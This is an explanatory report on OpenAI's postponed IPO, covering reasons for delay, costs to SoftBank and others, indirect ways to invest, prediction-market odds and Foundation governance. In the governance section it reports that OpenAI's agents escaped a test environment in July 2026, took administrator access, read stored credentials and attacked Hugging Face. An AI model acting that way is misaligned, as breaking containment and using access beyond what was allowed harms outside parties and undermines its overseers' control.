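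This explanation fits every date so far. Friar reportedly held her view before SpaceX listed and before the safety alarm in September, and Kitson reported that Brockman was still talking in November about being ready in 2027. Rolfes's objection that the filing was complete is weak, because a confidential draft doesn't have to be ready to publish. But nobody has said publicly which work remains unfinished, and a company might also say it wasn't ready if it disliked the price.

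Rolfes suggests that OpenAI had a reason to delay publishing its 2025 accounts. They showed a net loss of $38.5 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, and would have appeared around the same time as Anthropic's first operating profit, which Anthropic had forecast for the second quarter. A 2027 prospectus normally has to cover three years, so it would still include the 2025 figures, alongside a newer year with far higher revenue but also far higher cash burn.

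Private funding explains how OpenAI could delay its listing better than why it wanted to. Rolfes counts $181.2 billion of share capital raised since the company's founding and finds nothing that forces it to list. In July he could still assume that OpenAI would burn about $27 billion in 2026, so the March round alone seemed enough to last more than four years. At the later forecast of $45 billion a year, it would last less than three.

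In September an unnamed person told Bloomberg that a new private funding round could let OpenAI delay the listing by one or two quarters, Dina reported. The company has since struggled to fill that round. If private money was delaying the listing, the difficulty of raising it should now bring the date forward. A target in the first half of 2027 is at least consistent with that.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

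Most of these explanations are compatible. Falling technology shares lowered the price that OpenAI could expect, Altman wouldn't accept less than $1 trillion, and private money allowed him to refuse. Friar's concerns and Altman's worry about self-improving AI were also reasons to delay. Rolfes, however, contradicts Friar by holding that readiness was never the obstacle.

Comparing the published prospectus with the June draft should help settle that disagreement by showing how much the company had to add or correct. Companies also usually disclose any "material weakness", a flaw in their controls that could let a serious accounting error through. If OpenAI reports one that it spent late 2026 fixing, Friar's reported view will look right. A nearly finished June draft and few questions from the SEC would support Rolfes's view.

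Price and safety are harder to separate, because both give OpenAI a reason to wait. The most informative test would be whether OpenAI still held back when investors would clearly value it at more than $1 trillion. If it did, and cited a specific safety problem, that would be good evidence for Altman's account. If it instead hurried to list after a rise in AI shares, with nothing new to report on safety, the doubters would have the better explanation. Anthropic's rally to about $2.3 trillion by December 4 may soon provide such a test. A listing below $1 trillion would show that Altman would accept less than his minimum, though perhaps only once cash was running short.

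### Who paid for the delay?

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, suffered the most visible loss. Its shares fell more than 12% on June 26, the day after the *Times* report, their largest drop within a day in more than three months. According to Quartz, SoftBank had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI and had taken out a $40 billion bridge loan (short-term borrowing until longer-term money arrives), due in March 2027, to help pay for it.

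The original timetable would have suited that loan. If OpenAI had listed in mid-September 2026 with a 180-day lockup on SoftBank's shares, SoftBank could have started selling them in mid-March 2027. Even if OpenAI lists in January, the same lockup would last until July. SoftBank therefore has to repay or refinance the loan without selling OpenAI shares on an exchange, which may be why its investors reacted so strongly.

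Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley shares also slipped, Dina reports, but the fees at stake can't have mattered much. At the rate SpaceX paid, a $60 billion IPO would earn its underwriters about $400 million in total. Goldman alone takes in more than $50 billion of revenue a year, and the banks may still earn the fees later.

Employees had a partial substitute for a listing. Altman said in his June message that OpenAI would "very soon" launch a tender offer, a company-run sale of employees' shares, at $687.69 each. That price matched the $852 billion valuation from March. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in the autumn, each share would be worth about $1,000 if the number of shares had barely changed. Anyone who sold at the June price got cash early but missed that gain, which is still mostly on paper. Those who kept their shares may have to wait until late 2027 to sell on an exchange,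 because a lockup would probably apply to them too.

The cost to funds was small. If the fund in the earlier example had set aside its $500 million for OpenAI on May 27, it would have lost about $1.6 million by the day of the *Times* report, and it could then have invested the money elsewhere. Few funds seem to have set money aside, judging by the cash figures for those weeks.

Other companies that were hoping to list had to wait as well. In Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*, Brian White, a banker at Piper Sandler, said that OpenAI and Anthropic needed to list before other software companies could follow. Anthropic has since listed, and OpenAI's delay gave it the chance to set the price against which investors will judge OpenAI.

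### How reliable were the reports?

The reports predicted OpenAI's next step accurately but not its listing date. OpenAI confirmed its filing within three weeks of the May 20 stories. It said only that it had filed "recently", so it may have filed on the rumoured Friday. The *Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 eleven weeks before Altman publicly ruled out 2026, so the paper's unnamed sources evidently knew what was going on inside the company.

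| Reported | Expected listing | Who said so | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2027 | Friar, according to unnamed people (Reuters) | Still possible |
| October 2025 | Around late 2026 | Some advisers, according to unnamed people (Reuters) | Ruled out by Altman |
| January 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | *Wall Street Journal* report (Fortune) | Ruled out by Altman |
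| May 20 | As early as September | One unnamed person (BNN Bloomberg) | Missed |
| May 20 | Autumn | One unnamed person (Bloomberg) | Missed |
| June 8 | Within a year | Altman, in a leaked message (Babu) | Still possible |
| June 25 | Probably 2027 | Unnamed people (Quartz) | Still possible |
| August 19 | 2027, if not sooner | Friar, to staff (PYMNTS) | Still possible |
| September 12 | Not 2026 | Altman, on the record (Ma) | Holding |
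| December 1 | First half of 2027 | Press report (EconoTimes) | Open |

The early dates may well have accurately described OpenAI's plans at the time. Reuters' sources warned in October 2025 that the plans could change, and "as early as September" allows for any later month. Readers who took such phrases as forecasts mistook the earliest possible date for the likely one. Some of the people who supply these dates may also prefer an early listing, since bankers get paid only if the sale happens.

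Matching reports from several outlets were often weaker confirmation than they seemed. On May 20, Reuters and Bloomberg each relied on one unnamed source, possibly the same person. Much of the June 25 coverage traced back to a single *Times* article.

Altman's and Friar's statements have held up better, partly because they were vaguer. "Within the next year" allowed for any date up to June 8, 2027, and "2027, if not sooner" allowed for any date through the end of 2027. The current target is more precise and comes from the kind of source that was wrong about September, so a listing in the second half of 2027 would not be very surprising. That would also make Altman's June message to staff wrong.

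## How can investors bet on OpenAI before it lists?

Until OpenAI lists, hardly anyone can buy its shares, because the company has to approve every transfer. Investors can instead buy other investments whose value depends partly on OpenAI, but most of these track OpenAI's value only loosely.

| Route | What the buyer owns | Effect of a 20% rise in OpenAI | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank shares | Part of an investment company that owns about 13% of OpenAI | Adds about 5% to SoftBank's net assets | Anyone with a suitable brokerage account |
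| Microsoft shares | Part of a software company with a large OpenAI stake | Adds 1.5% to 1.7% to Microsoft's value | Anyone with a brokerage account |
| Nvidia or Oracle shares | Part of a supplier | No fixed link | Anyone with a brokerage account |
| Listed fund with a private stake | Part of a mixed portfolio | Depends on the size of the stake | Anyone with a brokerage account |
| Employee share sale | OpenAI shares | 20% | Investors OpenAI approves |
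| Special-purpose vehicle | Part of an entity that holds OpenAI shares, or says it does | Up to 20% before fees | In the US, mostly accredited investors |
| Token | A claim on whoever issued the token | Up to 20% before fees | Depends on the country |
| Future | A bet against other traders | 20% or more, if the contract tracks OpenAI | Depends on the country and platform |
| Prediction-market contract | A right to $1 or nothing | None directly | Adults, where it is legal |

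### Shares in OpenAI's owners

If an OpenAI stake makes up 10% of a company's market value, a 20% rise in OpenAI's value adds only 2% to the company's. The other 90% can easily fall enough to cancel that gain.

In February 2026 Jesse Sobelson, an analyst at the brokerage BTIG, called SoftBank "the only real way to directly play OpenAI in today's public markets", according to The Edge Singapore. SoftBank had paid $54.6 billion for its stake and valued it at $99.6 billion at the end of September, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026). It invested another $10 billion on October 1, bringing the stake's value to about $110 billion, or ¥17 trillion.

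SoftBank's assets minus its debts came to ¥72.3 trillion on June 30, according to SoftBank Group's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026). The OpenAI stake is about 24% of that, so a 20% rise in OpenAI's value would add nearly 5%. But the chip designer Arm made up 60% of SoftBank's holdings, and a 10% fall in Arm's shares would cancel the gain from a 29% rise in OpenAI's value.

SoftBank's shares cost ¥5,963 at the end of June, less than half of the ¥12,686 in net assets behind each one. This discount makes them look like a cheap way to invest in OpenAI, but it can last for years or widen because shareholders can't easily make SoftBank sell its investments and hand over the money.

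SoftBank's shares fell in the autumn while OpenAI's valuation rose, showing how loosely the two can be linked. OpenAI's new private round valued it 47% above its March price, adding about $50 billion to the paper value of SoftBank's stake. On November 10, four days after the first money reached OpenAI, SoftBank's shares were more than 50% below their June peak. 观点新媒体 attributes the fall to worries about SoftBank's debts and the US midterm elections. The next day the shares fell by as much as 11% after a quarterly loss, which Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) traces partly to $3.7 billion of charges on power equipment for data centres. On November 20 they dropped by up to 16.58% in a wider technology sell-off, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026).

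SoftBank's shareholders are also exposed to its debt. In September, the company raised $11.1 billion from a bond sale to pay for its last OpenAI instalment. Newtalk's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026) calls it the largest high-yield corporate bond sale on record. SoftBank has repaid the bridge financing it arranged for the investment, which removes one reason to hope for an early listing.

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's quarterly filing. If Microsoft bought no shares in the March round, its stake has since shrunk to around 23%. At OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, a 23% to 27% stake is worth $290 billion to $340 billion. Microsoft's market value was $3.94 trillion in early November, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). Microsoft's *Form 10-Q*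 (2026) lists 7.43 billion shares, so OpenAI accounts for roughly $39 to $45 of a $531 share.

Microsoft's profits are a poor guide to that value. OpenAI added only $207 million to them in the September quarter, Ehsan reports. Microsoft also owns part of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. In the June quarter, it booked a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic and marked OpenAI down by $600 million, according to Julie Bort of TechCrunch.

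Microsoft also depends on OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's contracted future sales in the last quarter of 2025, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Microsoft's earnings call. If OpenAI ran short of money, Microsoft could lose on both its stake in OpenAI and the contracts.

### Shares in its suppliers

Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI uses, and Oracle is building data centres for it. Their shareholders gain if OpenAI keeps spending and pays its bills, which isn't the same as OpenAI becoming more valuable. If OpenAI needed only half the computing power to serve its customers, its profit outlook would improve, but its suppliers could lose sales.

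Nvidia and Oracle share OpenAI's risks more than its gains. Ehsan argues that Nvidia depends on OpenAI's ability to raise money, and Oracle has borrowed heavily, relying on its $300 billion contract with OpenAI. A funding crisis at OpenAI would probably hurt both. Nvidia was also one of the main investors in OpenAI's March round, but that stake is small compared with the rest of its business.

### Funds that hold private stakes

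Some funds own shares in private companies that their investors couldn't buy directly. Ordinary US mutual funds and exchange-traded funds can put no more than 15% of their assets into investments that are hard to sell. If a fund put the full 15% into OpenAI and those shares rose 20%, the fund would gain only 3%. The Renaissance IPO ETF won't own OpenAI shares until after the listing.

Closed-end funds can hold much more. They have a fixed number of shares, so strong demand can push their price far above the value of their assets. Destiny Tech100, a closed-end fund with stakes in SpaceX and OpenAI, listed in New York in March 2024 with net assets of about $5 a share. Within two weeks its shares briefly traded above $100, about 20 times the value of the assets behind them.

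A much smaller premium can also wipe out the buyer's gain. Suppose a fund owns nothing but OpenAI shares and trades at twice their value. If the shares double in value and the premium disappears, the buyer has made nothing. A listing could remove the premium, since investors could then buy OpenAI shares directly.

### Employee sales and special-purpose vehicles

OpenAI sometimes lets employees sell shares to investors it has approved. In October 2025 they sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, to buyers that included SoftBank and the fund manager T. Rowe Price. These buyers own shares that OpenAI recognises, but ordinary investors can't apply to take part.

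Outsiders are more likely to come across a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or partnership set up to hold a single investment. Investors own part of the SPV, which owns the shares. In the US, SPVs mostly sell to accredited investors. A person can qualify with an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years ($300,000 with a spouse), net worth above $1 million excluding their main home, or certain professional licences. The income and wealth limits date from the 1980s, and many more households now qualify because of inflation. The INVEST Act, a House bill, would also let people qualify by passing an exam.

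Accredited investors still pay fees, which add up when one SPV buys into another. Suppose an investor puts in $100,000, and each of two SPVs takes 5% upfront and 20% of any profit. Only $90,250 goes into shares. If the shares then rise 50%, the investor ends up with about $121,800, a gain of 22%. The shares would have to rise 12% for the investor to break even.

The stake may also be worthless. OpenAI (2025) warned that any direct or indirect transfer of its shares without its written consent is void. Its notice covers stakes in SPVs, tokens and "forward" contracts, in which a seller typically promises to hand over shares later. If a firm is evading the restrictions, the sale "will not be recognized and carry no economic value to you". OpenAI also said that such deals could invalidate the underlying shares, so a buyer separated from the shares by two SPVs could lose money because of a transfer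 they did not know about.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to discourage these sales, because it wants to control who owns its shares and the price they sell for. It also acknowledged that some offers are legitimate. A careful buyer would therefore ask to see both OpenAI's written consent and proof that the SPV owns the shares.

Anthropic gave a similar warning before its own listing and named a firm, Unicorns Exchange, whose sales of Anthropic shares it considers void. Buyers can also run into problems when the company whose shares are being sold takes no action. Linqto, a platform that sold stakes in private companies such as the payments firm Ripple, filed for bankruptcy in July 2025 after its new managers found that customers might not own what they thought they had bought.

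### Tokens and futures

A token is a digital record that people can trade on a blockchain, a shared database. Platforms that sell tokens linked to private companies usually put shares into an SPV and sell claims on it, according to Sacra's *Legal Risks for Tokenized SPVs*. The buyer therefore takes on all the risks of an SPV and also depends on the platform.

In the summer of 2025 the broker Robinhood gave OpenAI tokens to customers in the European Union. OpenAI said that the tokens were not OpenAI equity and that it had not approved them. Lithuania's central bank, which supervises Robinhood in the EU, asked Robinhood to explain the tokens. That September the EU's securities regulator warned that buyers could misunderstand tokens that track a share but give no shareholder rights. SEC staff noted in January 2026 that people who hold a third party's token can lose money if that party goes bankrupt,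 a risk that direct shareholders don't have.

Futures avoid the problem of transferring shares because nobody has to own any OpenAI shares. The prediction-market company Polymarket has a section for pre-IPO "perps", or perpetual futures, which are contracts with no end date. Traders gain or lose as the contract's price moves. For a listed company, regular payments between traders keep that price close to the share price on an exchange. OpenAI has no exchange price, so the contract's price can drift far from what investors would pay for actual shares.

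Borrowing makes this more dangerous. A trader who puts down $1,000 to control $5,000 of exposure loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls 20%. The valuation that OpenAI reportedly sought fell by about 11% in the autumn, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. If the contract had fallen by the same percentage, the trader would have lost more than half of the $1,000.

### Did prediction markets see the delay coming?

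Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a contract that costs 53 cents implies a probability of about 53%. Yang's *Pre-IPO Betting Boom Hits Prediction Markets* describes how people who can't buy shares in private companies bet on their listing dates and valuations instead.

Traders can lose a bet on OpenAI's value even if they estimate it correctly. In August, traders in Polymarket's *OpenAI IPO closing market cap* put the chance of a value between $1 trillion and $1.25 trillion at 4.3%, but the contract paid only if OpenAI listed in 2026. They put the chance of a listing that year at 20%. If OpenAI lists in 2027 at $1.1 trillion, anyone who bought the contract will have lost their whole stake.

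Traders predicted Anthropic's valuation fairly well. Before the company listed, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* (2026) gave a 66% chance that it would be between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. The offer price put Anthropic near the bottom of that range and the first-day close put it near the top.

*Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs* (Armani, 2026) compares bets on the date of OpenAI's listing on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi. Kalshi's contract paid out once OpenAI confirmed an IPO, for example by setting a price, while Polymarket's required the shares to start trading. These events are normally only a day or two apart.

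| Date in 2026 | Kalshi, by September 30 | Polymarket, by September 30 | Kalshi, by December 31 | Polymarket, by December 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | 59% | 39% | 86% | 71% |
| June 24 | 24% | 15% | 64% | 53% |
| Around August | | 1% | | 18% |

The August figures come from a later version of Polymarket's contract, *OpenAI IPO by...?*

Much of the June drop came on June 10, when the press reported Altman's remark that OpenAI would list "within the next year". The odds of an announcement before November fell by 39 percentage points to 43%, according to Octagon AI (2026). Traders did not anticipate the *New York Times* report on June 25 that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. The day before, traders on both platforms still thought a 2026 listing more likely than not.

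When Altman ruled out a 2026 listing on September 12, traders learned little, because they mostly no longer expected OpenAI to list that year. Two days later, Kalshi's odds that Anthropic would list before OpenAI were 93%, after a tie in June, according to McIntyre's *Anthropic Will Have IPO Before OpenAI Kalshi Says* (2026). The traders were right, although McIntyre dismissed them as gamblers without any real knowledge. By October 19, Anthropic was the only company with better than even odds of announcing an IPO in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%* (2026).

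One way to grade a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If OpenAI doesn't list in December, Polymarket's year-end forecast will score 0.50 for June 2, 0.28 for June 24 and 0.03 for August, which would make both June forecasts worse than always saying 50%.

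The same method gives much better scores, about 0.07 each, for the forecasts on the other two companies. On April 1 traders gave SpaceX a 72% to 74% chance of listing by the end of June, and on June 24 Polymarket traders gave Anthropic a 74% chance of listing by the end of the year. Three companies are too few to judge the markets, and even a good forecaster should be wrong 29% of the time when predicting events with 71% confidence.

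Traders mostly reacted to public news. The odds on SpaceX jumped on May 15, when the press reported a faster timetable, and again on May 20, when the company published its S-1. By June 24 people had also traded only about $1.24 million of contracts on OpenAI's listing date, so a fund deciding when to raise $500 million in cash would have learned little from the odds that wasn't in the newspapers.

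## Who would control a listed OpenAI, and what would change for safety?

People who buy OpenAI shares in an IPO won't be able to choose the company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with about 22% of the shares, appoints the entire board. OpenAI's published agreements with two state attorneys general don't end that power when the shares start trading.

### Ownership and control since October 2025

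In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects, whereas directors of an ordinary company mainly serve its shareholders. OpenAI's stated benefit is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity.

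The reorganisation also removed a limit on investors' returns. Under that limit, any profit above 100 times their original investment would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Investors now own ordinary shares, which are much easier to sell to the public.

The Foundation also owns ordinary shares, but its control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which only it holds. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation had 26% of the company when the reorganisation closed, Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. New investors have since diluted those stakes. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia, which made up most of the $122 billion round the company completed in March.

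| Holder | Stake after the March 2026 round | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 22.3% | 26%, diluted by $122 billion of new shares |
| Microsoft | At least 23% | 27%, diluted in the same way, plus anything it bought in March |
| SoftBank | About 13% | Includes its October payment |
| Amazon | Roughly 5% | Press report |
| Nvidia | About 3.5% | $30 billion out of $852 billion |
| Everyone else | About a third | Remainder |

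The Foundation's figure comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who opposed the restructuring. Amazon's figure comes from a *Financial Times* report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Deutscher lists Microsoft among the March investors but doesn't say how much it invested.

The $11 billion that investors paid in November would dilute the Foundation's stake to about 22.1%, and selling 6% of the company in an IPO would reduce it to just below 21%. The Foundation's right to appoint directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake, so it could keep control with a much smaller one.

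The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the share price. At the end of 2025 its shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). One of those rights, a warrant, pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Starting from the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, OpenAI would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) argued that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

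### What the attorneys general secured

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

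The most unusual condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the normal duty to balance the two. The condition is in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a director. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety. OpenAI has not published that contract or the 2024 document that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell exactly which decisions that authority covers.

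The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, create new shares that vote in director elections. Before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. The attorney general can use that time to investigate or go to court, but has no veto. The agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing.

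### Does the Foundation use its power?

In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten board members, all except Kolter, were also directors of the company the Foundation is supposed to oversee. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The two directors the Foundation added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

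Under the conditions, OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since chosen Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has worked on AI testing for the US government. He also joined the safety committee. He and Kolter can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote. On the Foundation's board, they have two of the 11 votes, unless someone has left.

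It has also become harder to fire Altman. Two-thirds of the company's directors who aren't employees must now agree to dismiss the chief executive, according to court documents described in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). On a board of nine that includes Altman, that means six votes out of eight. Previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The Foundation could get around the new rule by replacing the company's directors first, but most of them also sit on the Foundation's own board.

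Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Kolter has since provided some evidence, testifying in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. In the published extract, he didn't say which models these were or how long they were delayed, so it's hard to know whether the requests hurt the business much.

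The events of July 2026 are less reassuring. OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but decided they didn't need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the safety committee about these warnings. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee, whose members all work part-time, has its own staff.

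### What could new shareholders contest?

None of the published powers expires when OpenAI lists. The Foundation keeps its Class N rights unless its board gives them up, and the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions stays in the certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the safety committee's contract will also remain in force. The contract is private, so outsiders cannot check this.

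Shareholders' one power over the board is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation holds 21%, its opponents would need about 84% of the other shares. They could not succeed if Microsoft sided with the Foundation. Even if they won, they could remove only three of nine directors in that time, and the Foundation would appoint the replacements.

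Lawsuits are a more realistic way to put pressure on the company. Delaware lets shareholders sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit. While the company is private, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of it, a stake worth $25 billion at the latest valuation. Only a few holders own that much on their own. Once the company lists, $2 million of shares is enough, so thousands of investors could sue, including those who think OpenAI gives too little weight to its mission.

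Shareholders who sued the directors would rarely win, because Delaware courts accept a decision by informed directors with no conflict of interest unless no sensible person would have made it. For safety decisions, directors also have the stronger defence that they weren't allowed to consider profit. If OpenAI held back a model for six months because it could help people break into computer systems, a shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would probably lose. If OpenAI instead turned down a profitable military contract, the case might depend on whether that counted as a safety decision.

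US exchange rules could in theory let OpenAI have fewer independent directors than the attorneys general require. The exchanges normally require most directors to be independent, but they exempt companies in which one holder controls more than half of the votes for directors, and the Foundation controls all of those votes at OpenAI. California's agreement requires an independent majority anyway, although the company's board decides who counts as independent.

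The S-1 should settle several of these points. It must describe the share classes, disclose the directors' stakes, name the independent directors, and attach the certificate of incorporation and bylaws. If the safety committee's contract is material to the business, OpenAI would normally have to attach at least part of that too.

It must also describe major lawsuits, including one that challenged OpenAI's whole structure. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. He wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company, and OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026).

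Musk lost on May 18, 2026, when a jury decided after two hours that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. Musk then announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The judge suggested that Musk would struggle to win it. The appeal remains a risk for buyers of OpenAI's shares, since a reversal could reopen the question of whether the company was entitled to its present form.

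### Anthropic's founders kept the votes

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it listed without giving public shareholders much say. *Fortune* described the arrangement in October, when Anthropic published its S-1. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else.

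| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses directors? | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects a majority |
| Who decides most other votes? | Shareholders, but the Foundation can block changes such as a sale of the company | The co-founders, with 50.1% |
| What would end this control? | The Foundation gives up its Class N shares | Fewer than three co-founders remain in their company for 90 days, or an amendment changes the trust's powers |

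The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and they can do so without losing their voting power. A fall in the share price would therefore cost them less personally than it would cost most founders, and they could make a decision that hurts other shareholders while bearing only a small part of the loss.

The attorneys general can take the OpenAI Foundation to court if it neglects its charitable purpose. Anthropic was never a charity and has no equivalent supervisor. But Anthropic's trustees are separate from its management, while most of the Foundation's directors also run the company they oversee. If those directors put their role at the company ahead of their role at the Foundation, the Foundation's legal powers would have little effect.

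### How a share price could affect safety decisions

Employees of a listed company can see what their shares are worth throughout the trading day. At the $1.25 trillion valuation, an OpenAI employee with 2,000 shares holds about $2 million in stock. If a listed OpenAI halted a release and its shares fell 20% that day, the employee would lose about $400,000. At a private company, the same loss might not appear until the next funding round, when it would be hard to trace to one decision. Safety staff at a listed OpenAI who called for a halt would have to face colleagues who knew how much money it had lost them.

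Listed companies also report every quarter, and missing investors' expectations can hurt them. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed about 400 financial executives. Around 80% said they would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety testing looks vulnerable to such cuts because it costs money now to prevent accidents that might otherwise happen later.

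Some evidence suggests that listing changes what companies do. Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies might withdraw because their prospects are poor, so he used swings in the Nasdaq index after filing, which affect whether an IPO goes ahead but have little to do with a particular company's research. After listing, companies produced about as many patents, but other inventors cited those patents less often. Many of the best inventors left, and those who stayed did weaker work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new people and buying inventions from outside.

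*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) similarly found that listed US companies invested less than comparable private ones and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. But most of those private companies had only a few owners and no plans to raise vast sums, so they don't resemble OpenAI much.

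Acharya and Xu's *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017) found that in industries that rely on outside money, listed companies produced more and better patents than comparable private ones. Those industries are closer to OpenAI's situation, because few companies rely on outside money more than OpenAI does. But better companies may be more likely to list, and matching them with similar private ones can't fully correct for that.

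None of these studies measured safety work, and what is good for research could be bad for safety. If listing made OpenAI's research less inventive, as Bernstein would predict, dangerous capabilities might arrive later. Public investors could also slow the company more than any request from its safety committee if they refused to fund its $856 billion computing plan. The studies support the narrower claim that listing can drive away skilled staff and make managers care more about the next quarter. OpenAI already lets employees sell shares, so some of the departures that normally follow an IPO may already have happened.

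### What disclosure would add

The main argument that listing helps safety is that investors can make a listed company pay for misleading statements. If OpenAI's S-1 contains a serious error or omission, IPO buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Its directors and underwriters are also liable unless they can show that they checked carefully. Most of the Foundation's directors would sign the S-1 as company directors, so they would have a personal reason to ask what happened in the Hugging Face attack and whether it could happen again.

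Once listed, OpenAI would also have to report any material cyber incident, meaning one important to a reasonable investor. Rules that the SEC adopted in 2023 require a company to do so within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. In July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the company's internal systems, read hundreds of stored credentials and attacked another company. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the incident publicly. The rule wouldn't have helped OpenAI notice sooner, because the four days start only once a company knows enough to judge whether an incident is material.

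OpenAI then published a technical report in August, and the outside groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour. These publications contain far more detail than a typical risk factor. Listing would make disclosure more reliable, but lawyers might make it less candid, because shareholders could use any frank sentence in a lawsuit.

A California law already lets the state fine AI developers up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow their own published safety frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to comply with that law and with EU rules, and Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the company's older one. The older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the new one says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The new one also applies largely to released models, although the July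 attack involved unreleased ones. OpenAI kept the older framework in force, but it left those stronger promises out of the one where breaking them could lead to a fine.

Outsiders learned from Anthropic's prospectus who holds the votes, how much cash the company has and how much it loses, all of which matter for safety. A company can afford to stop a release only if it doesn't urgently need the revenue. Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the third quarter and already had over $100 billion in June, before its IPO. Readers of the prospectus can tell that the company could survive a long pause and that its co-founders and trust could order one without asking public shareholders, but not whether they would.

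### Is a private OpenAI freer to pause?

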